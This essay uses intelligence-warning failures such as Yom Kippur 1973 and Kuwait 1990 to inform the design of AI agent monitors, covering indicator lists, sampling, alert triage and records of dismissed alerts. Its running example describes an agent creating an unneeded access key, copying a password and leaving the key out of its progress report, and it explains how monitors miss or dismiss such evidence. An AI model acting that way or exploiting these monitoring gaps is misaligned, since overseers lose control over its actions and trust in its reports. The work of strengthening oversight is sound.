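Analysts with good sources have also looked for the wrong thing. In the summer of 1961, enormous numbers of East Germans were leaving for the West through Berlin, where they could still cross from the Soviet sector into the western ones. American agencies had special indicator lists for Berlin and believed they had better sources there than anywhere else in the communist world.

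In the early hours of 13 August, East Germany closed the border between the sectors. Grabo knew of many cases in which officials had overlooked indications, but found hardly any overlooked indications in this one. Analysts had studied the evidence carefully, and it led them to expect that East Germany would instead close the border around Berlin, to stop its citizens from reaching the city at all. That would have been less drastic and less effective, and would not have violated the four-power agreements on Berlin's status.

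The analysts had understood the problem that East Germany wanted to solve, but they expected the wrong solution. Crews prepared the actual solution almost in view of Western patrols and still achieved nearly total surprise. Grabo partly blamed a misplaced confidence that such good sources would produce a leak. She concluded that the anomalies analysts see are probably a small fraction of what is going on, even where coverage is good.

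A monitor can make the same mistake when some of the evidence fits its list. In the migration, the second key matches the indicator for unneeded access. That match might lead an investigator to cancel the key and close the case, overlooking the password that the agent had also copied from the settings file.

### Kuwait, August 1990

Indicators worked much better before Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The staff of Charles Allen, the US national intelligence officer for warning, had studied how countries prepare for war and learned that states with centrally planned economies, including Iraq, begin by diverting resources from civilian life to the armed forces. Troop movements alone could be an exercise or a bluff, but a large build-up of supplies behind the troops was much stronger evidence.

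In January 1990 Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, asked for help reviewing the indicators of an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Allen's staff expected months of general preparation, after which Iraq would take about 12 days to mobilise a corps and move it into position.

On 19 July they received a report that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, had ordered two divisions of his Republican Guard to the Kuwaiti border. They confirmed the first movements on 21 July, and on 23 July they detected a large build-up of supplies just north of the border. Long lines of trucks were heading south from Baghdad, which suggested that Iraq was taking vehicles from civilian use. On 25 July Allen issued a "warning of war" that put the chance of a military incursion above 60 per cent. Iraq invaded on 2 August, 12 days after the first confirmed movements.

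Allen recalled that the preparations almost mirrored the events and indicators his staff had supplied to Central Command. The list helped them recognise which evidence could distinguish an attack from a bluff, and take that evidence seriously when most senior officials thought an invasion unlikely. This is good evidence that a list can catch something improbable, though it comes from Allen himself, who turned out to be right.

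But people had foreseen the invasion of Kuwait. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated a scenario for it in August 1989, and Central Command used the scenario in an exercise in July 1990. Allen's staff could write useful indicators because they had a particular attack in mind.

Mitzel (1997) argues in *When Will We Listen?* that a different kind of evidence, a small sample of Saddam Hussein's speeches and the Iraqi press, should have led analysts to consider an invasion nearly certain by 17 July. Hindsight probably makes these speeches look clearer than they were. On 3 April, for example, Saddam Hussein threatened to "make fire eat up half of Israel" if it attacked Iraq. An indicator for threats against another country would have matched that speech, but the country he invaded four months later was Kuwait. To learn how well such speeches predict an invasion, researchers would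 also have to study leaders who made similar threats and did not attack.

### Trials of structured techniques

Berlin and Kuwait are well known because of how they ended, so they can't show how often lists succeed. Controlled experiments could give a better idea, but few exist. After the intelligence failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, American agencies greatly increased their use of "structured analytic techniques", set procedures that make analysts' reasoning explicit. Indicator lists are among the most common. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND review, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved analysis.

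Earlier experiments had mixed results. A structured method for testing hypotheses made military analysts much more accurate in one of two trials and had little effect in the other. In two other experiments, developing scenarios made predictions less accurate, although agencies generally use scenarios to prepare for several futures rather than to predict one.

Artner and colleagues also read 63 intelligence papers and found that those using structured techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes. They judged the papers by standards such as clear logic and relevance, and did not check which forecasts came true. Only three papers used indicators. The reviewers praised one of the three, but cautioned that indicators are based on historical precedents, which may not signal a break with the past.

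Researchers have tested one technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, more closely. An analyst draws a table with possible explanations in columns and evidence in rows, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) summarises a trial in which half of 50 analysts learned and used this method.

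The analysts in that trial estimated, from 12 facts about a man, the probability that he belonged to each of four tribes. The method did not make them more accurate. Their four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the total averaged 154 per cent without the method and 177 per cent with it, a difference that may be due to chance. But the analysts who used the method were far better at rating how useful each fact was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17 for the others. This fits Edwards' view of what people do well and badly.

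The design of the table may matter too. In an experiment with 161 university staff and students, Dhami and colleagues found that the usual layout did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to rely on evidence that supports a favoured explanation, but swapping the rows and columns did. In a second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts did not show the bias, so there was little to reduce. Companies that design tables for AI monitors should probably test the layout, since models may respond to it differently from people.

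The trial with the tribes has the same gap as the ledger experiment, because the analysts received a complete list of possible answers. Researchers could test the harder case by leaving the man's real tribe off the list and seeing how many analysts notice that none of the listed tribes fit.

### A place for anomalies that match nothing

The simplest way to fix an incomplete list is to let the monitor also record things that are not on it. Anthropic did this with the summariser that caught attempts to buy explosive precursors. A ledger could do the same with a final field for anything the agent did that would not happen in a normal run.

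People tend to underuse a catch-all category. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts a system's possible failures into branches. For a car that won't start, the branches might include the battery, the fuel and the ignition. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of a 1978 paper, found that people were quite insensitive to what a tree left out, even when it had a branch for all other problems. If somebody removes the battery branch, its share of the probability should move to "all other", but Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, write that people do not transfer it fully.

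These experiments were about people's estimates of probability, and a language model filling in a log may behave differently. A company can find out by removing items from its own list. Suppose a monitor records 90 per cent of the spare keys in a set of test runs when "creates unneeded access" is on the list. The company then deletes that item and runs the monitor again. If the monitor now records only 30 per cent of the keys under "unmatched", it probably misses most of the comparable dangers that nobody has listed. The company could repeat this for each item, and would learn more than by testing the complete list again.

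A monitor told to record "anything odd" may fill the field with crashed scripts, or leave it empty because each step has an ordinary explanation. A description of what the task requires, like the "expected" column in the chronology, gives it a better basis for deciding what to record.

### Revision after each incident

An entry that matches no indicator but turns out to matter should become an indicator. Similarly, Grabo wanted analysts to add, rename and divide the headings in their files as they learned more.

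Revising an indicator list probably helps AI companies more than it helped Cold War analysts. East Germany could close the sector border by surprise only once. A company may have thousands of agents running on the same model, so behavior that causes trouble in one run is likely to appear in others. The company can also test a new indicator on its stored transcripts and drop it if it matches too many runs where nothing went wrong.

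The wording of a new item determines how much else it will catch. After someone misuses the spare key, the company might add "the agent creates a second database key". An agent that created a new user account instead would not match. "The agent creates access that will outlast the task" covers both but causes more false alarms. If a company always describes the last incident exactly, its list will get longer without getting much better at catching the next one.

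### Random samples of the full record

A company revises its list only when somebody notices an incident, so it also has to check runs in which the list found nothing. A long quiet period is not a substitute for these checks. Grabo pointed out that things were normal about 95 per cent of the time, so analysts who reported that all was well would usually be right even if they had received no information. Likewise, if nearly all runs are sound, a monitor with an empty list will usually be correct when it reports no problems.

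The company can estimate what its list misses by having someone, or another model, read complete transcripts chosen at random from the runs that the list did not flag. If 1 per cent of those runs contained trouble that the reader would recognise, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A clean sample of that size is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, but a company with a million runs a year could still have several thousand bad ones.

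Finding rare problems requires far larger samples. If one cleared run in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including one, while a sample of 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance. If the transcripts are as long as the migration's and the model costs a dollar per million tokens, reading the smaller sample would cost $150 and reading the larger one $15,000. A company could afford the larger sample from time to time, but people could then check only the runs the model picked out.

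The reader should start with an open question, such as whether the task required each step, instead of the company's indicator list, because the purpose is to find what the list leaves out. Asking this about the migration would bring up the settings file at step 31, but the reader would probably also have to consider dozens of harmless detours.

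## Whether warnings fail because evidence is lost or because it is disbelieved

Even if a monitor records every odd step, someone still has to believe its alert and act on it. Scholars of surprise attacks have argued for decades about whether governments lose the evidence of an attack or have it but disbelieve it. If they usually disbelieve it, a better memory would prevent few disasters.

### The dispute over surprise attacks

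Wohlstetter blamed the surprise at Pearl Harbor largely on noise, which suggests that better sorting and storage of signals would have helped. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, and Ariel Levite, a political scientist, argued that there was little true warning to sort, because the evidence pointed to war but not to Hawaii. If they are right, the Americans needed better sources of intelligence more than a better way to organize what they had.

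In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts put most of the blame for intelligence failures on leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He also thought some failures were inevitable, because evidence is ambiguous and reforms tend not to last. In his view, the usual remedies take more time than leaders have or create new problems, as when an agency that always assumes the worst raises more false alarms. The CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, quotes him as writing that failures "occur more often at the consuming than the producing end".

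Grabo gives evidence for both explanations. At a meeting of several agencies, somebody recalled that indications analysts had been right about Korea in 1950. A newcomer replied that "you couldn't have done a very good job, because no one believed you". Grabo also wrote that the review after every great warning crisis had found relevant facts that the agencies held but had not considered.

Most of these arguments rest on failures, which cannot show what a successful warning needs. *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (Dahl, 2013) compared failures with successes and found that success required both precise intelligence about the particular attack and decision-makers willing to listen. One success was the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when the US Navy ambushed a Japanese fleet six months after Pearl Harbor. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Dahl concluded that intelligence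 officers had presented information before both Pearl Harbor and Midway, and that the main difference was that commanders were receptive before Midway.

The comparison can't settle the dispute, because the evidence had improved as well. By June 1942 American codebreakers were reading enough Japanese naval traffic to identify the target and the approximate date. Commanders who had lived through Pearl Harbor also needed little persuading that Japanese carriers could cross the Pacific.

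Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a clearer case of disbelief. American and British intelligence services warned of an attack three months ahead, and the United States made its warnings public. The invasion still surprised France and Germany. Copple attributes this to their refusal to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

Leaders can also believe a warning and do too little about it. Davis (2003), a researcher at a CIA centre for the study of analysis, reviewed the public record on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even allowing for hindsight bias, he concluded that intelligence agencies had warned in general terms of a major attack, and that many responsible officials had received and believed the warning. The government did not take protective measures to match. Tougher passenger screening, for example, would have cost money and annoyed travellers.

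Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that scholars should stop sorting warnings into successes and failures. She grades them on three dimensions, each running from complete failure to full success. The migration shows how the dimensions could apply to a monitor:

| Dimension | Ikani's question | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Was the warning accurate, clear and timely? | Did the monitor connect the odd steps before anyone misused the key? |
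| Process | Did it reach the right people? | Did the alert reach somebody who could cancel the key? |
| Political | Were they receptive? | Did that person take it seriously? |

Ikani applied the scheme to 23 public records on three cases: the British response to COVID-19, Russian interference in the 2016 American election, and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea. Performance often differed across dimensions. A better memory would mainly improve a monitor's score on the first dimension, but it could also affect the third if it made alerts more convincing.

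### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, starting a war in which more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, asks why Israeli intelligence misread its neighbours' intentions even though it had "ample and accurate information" on their military moves.

The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that intelligence officers had clung to a theory known as "the conception", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to attack Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had made the theory obsolete in 1972 by deciding on a limited war with the weapons he already had. The director of military intelligence, Major General Eli Zeira, had assured the army that he could give enough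 notice for an orderly call-up of reserves.

Israeli analysts saw the troops gathering on both fronts, but they thought the Syrian deployment was defensive and the Egyptian one was an exercise. An exercise was plausible because Egypt had held one near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s. Copple describes the exercises as a deliberate effort to get Israel used to seeing Egyptian troops there. Egypt called up reservists for the 1973 exercise too, and publicly released 20,000 of them two days before the attack.

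The forces on the two fronts were larger than any Israel had seen there before. A chronology that gave the size of each earlier exercise would have made "another exercise" a less convincing explanation for the buildup. Without those figures, the earlier exercises made the buildup look normal.

Other evidence did not make it up the chain of command. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* recounts that on 1 and 3 October Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, who tracked Egyptian units for Israel's Southern Command, gave his superior documents that pointed to preparations for war. The superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, fully accepted the conception and disregarded the documents, and they did not reach the heads of military intelligence.

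Aviezer Ya'ari, who headed the Syrian branch of military intelligence, bypassed the usual procedure and told Northern Command that he thought war was likely. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, he later testified that his superior had reprimanded him for it.

A telegram might also have explained why Soviet personnel were suddenly leaving Egypt and Syria. The Times of Israel's *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe* reports that it firmly indicated an imminent attack, but that the officer who received it did not pass it on. He recalled the head of his shift telling him that Zeira had ordered them to hold it. Zeira never admitted giving such an order.

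On 5 October military intelligence sent Israel's leaders a review that listed many warning signs but, in paragraph 40, judged the probability of war to be low. By then five of the six senior analysts who worked on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read the review did not know this. Zeira did not report that war was coming until about 4:30 the next morning, after fresh intelligence arrived. He said it would begin at six that evening, but it began at about two in the afternoon.

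In these cases, the evidence or dissenting opinion existed, but someone more senior discounted it or reportedly held it back. Because people at one level disbelieved it, people at the next level did not see it. A larger archive would not have fixed this, because Siman-Tov's documents were already in a file. Someone who did not share Gedalia's view needed to read them too.

Disbelief also kept Israel from collecting evidence. It had secret listening devices in Egypt, which its leaders saw as insurance against a surprise. Zeira reportedly ran them for only a few hours, several days before the war, because he thought an attack unlikely and did not want to put them at risk. The leaders were reassured when they heard of no unusual intercepts. Zeira disputes parts of this account, but the commission found that his confidence in the conception had led him to neglect measures that might have revealed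 more.

Leaders can also go wrong by favoring raw reports over their analysts' work. Betts notes that a Senate committee blamed an American failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 on decision-makers' concentration on the latest raw data at the expense of finished analysis.

After the war, Israeli military intelligence set up a "devil's advocate" department to argue against prevailing assessments. It was still operating in early 2023, but Israel did not foresee the Hamas attack that October. This failure fits Betts's doubts about institutional remedies, though one case does not prove the department useless.

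### The same faults in monitors

AI monitors fail both by missing evidence and by dismissing it. The monitors that Martin and Roger tested mostly missed it, while METR's more often detected it but classified it as harmless. Anthropic's second-stage monitor dropped the alerts about Mythos Preview's deleted jobs, much as Gedalia stopped Siman-Tov's reports.

A retention rule affects how long a monitor's wrong judgement lasts, although it cannot make the monitor believe what it sees. If only a summary remains, nobody can revisit the monitor's judgement of a step it left out. If the step is kept in a full log or as a row in a chronology, a more sceptical reader can still overrule the monitor.

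This makes memory more useful than the argument from disbelief suggests. In October 1973 many people in Israel doubted the official view. If each had been able to read the others' evidence, they would have had a stronger case, although Zeira might still have rejected it.

### Two hundred thousand alerts

Disbelief is often reasonable. Betts repeats a story about an official who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. He rejected his colleagues' predictions of war every year and was supposedly wrong only twice.

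A reviewer of AI alerts could build up a similar record. Suppose a company's agents complete ten million runs a year and 1,000 of them are bad. The company's monitor catches 80 per cent of the bad runs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. Reviewers receive about 200,000 false alerts and 800 real ones, or 250 false alerts for every real one, so someone who closed every alert unread would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. At ten minutes each, reviewing the alerts would occupy about 20 people full-time.

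Suppose the monitor catches 80 per cent of the 1,000 bad runs, but reviewers wrongly dismiss half of the real alerts. The company then acts on only 400 bad runs. If a better memory raises the catch rate to 90 per cent, the company acts on 450. If it instead keeps the old monitor and its reviewers dismiss only a quarter of the real alerts, it acts on 600. In this example, wrongly dismissed alerts are a bigger problem than the monitor's memory.

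False alarms can also reduce the credibility of the people who raise them. Israel's high command had thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October, and no attack came in May. Betts reports that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with intelligence officers as a result and could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Betts heard this privately from another scholar, so it is fairly weak evidence. But Davis also lists officials' memories of earlier false alarms among the reasons they reject a sound warning or delay acting on it.

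Some correct warnings look like false alarms. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off after losing the advantage of surprise, the prediction turns out wrong because the warning worked, a point Betts credits to Shlaim. Similarly, an agent might delete the second access key after an engineer asks about it. If a reviewer then closes the alert as a false alarm, the monitor will look worse than it is. "Closed after the key was deleted" would be a more useful entry.

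A stricter threshold is the obvious remedy, but weak signals would be among the first things it excluded. A company can reduce this loss by having the monitor record weak signals in the chronology without alerting anyone.

A monitor can also make the reviewer's decision easier. If an alert gives only a suspicion score of 4 out of 5, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent is dangerous. If the alert identifies the second key, points to step 122 and offers to cancel the key, the reviewer only has to decide whether to cancel it. Suppose cancelling a key the company needs costs $50 of an engineer's time, and a misused key costs $100,000. Cancelling is then worthwhile if the chance of misuse is above 0.05 per cent, so the engineer can think the agent is almost certainly innocent and still cancel the key.

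Davis makes a similar case for governments. He argues that they should judge warning by how much it limits damage, not by how accurately it predicts events, just as a homeowner fits good locks without knowing when a burglar will come. In 1973 Israel relied so heavily on the promise of early warning that, according to the Agranat Commission, it had no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold off a surprise attack on both fronts. A company relies on its monitor in the same way if it lets agents create access keys that never expire. Keys that expire after a day would limit the damage even if every reviewer dismissed the alert.

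### Remembering what reviewers dismissed

Suppose steps 78, 122 and 187 of the migration each raise an alert, and a different reviewer handles each one. Each reviewer accepts an innocent explanation, such as two scripts needing separate keys, and closes the alert within minutes without knowing about the other two alerts.

Suppose also that each step has a likelihood ratio of 3 and that one run in 100 is bad. Any one step raises the chance that the run is bad from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, so each reviewer has good reason to move on. If the steps are independent, all three raise it to about 21 per cent. The company never reaches that figure, because each reviewer starts again from 1 per cent.

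The ratio of 3 already allows for innocent explanations, since agents in sound runs also create spare keys. Thinking of such an explanation therefore adds no evidence and does not justify starting the estimate again, but checking whether it is true does add evidence. If an engineer finds the second script and sees that it uses the second key, step 122 loses most of its weight, and the chance of trouble falls to about 8 per cent. If there is no second script, the chance rises.

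A monitor should therefore keep dismissed alerts along with the reasons for dismissing them, and note whether anybody checked those reasons. For the migration, the record might look like this:

| Step | Reason for dismissal | Checked? | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | The test checked the old database's layout | No | The test's owner says it still applied |
| 122 | Two scripts needed separate keys | No | No second script exists |
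| 187 | Progress notes are often vague | No | The agent omits the key again when asked for a full list |

A reviewer who receives the alert for step 187 with this record attached can see that the explanation for that step would be the third in one run to go unchecked. Checking whether the second script exists might take five minutes, and the result would help in judging more than one row of the record. If the script does not exist, the omission of the key from the progress note would also be harder to excuse.

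The record is also useful across runs. Suppose reviewers closed 400 alerts about spare keys last year with the explanation "two scripts needed separate keys". If the company checks 50 of these at random and finds a second script in only 20, it can estimate that the explanation was wrong in about 240 of the 400 cases. Most of those keys may still be harmless, but the company has learned that its reviewers were using a stock excuse.

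Remembering dismissals could also make reviewers more complacent. Israeli analysts remembered the earlier Egyptian exercises, and this helped them to dismiss the last one. A reviewer who sees that colleagues have closed two similar alerts may take this as permission to close another. The label "unchecked" should help, because it shows that the earlier reviewers had only guessed. Reviewers could also read the events and write down a first opinion before they see anyone else's explanation.

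A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and treat many dismissals as proof of guilt. The reviewer needs to know how many dismissals an honest run usually produces, just as an analyst in 1973 needed to know the usual size of an Egyptian exercise.

To test whether the record helps, companies could plant misbehaviour in some runs, pair each with a matching clean run that raises similar alerts, and show reviewers the last alert either alone or with the earlier dismissals attached. The record is worth keeping if it leads reviewers to investigate more of the bad runs but few more of the clean ones. An equal increase in both would mean it had only made reviewers more suspicious. The same test would work for a second-stage monitor, which may be more likely than a person to accept an explanation because an earlier model wrote it down.
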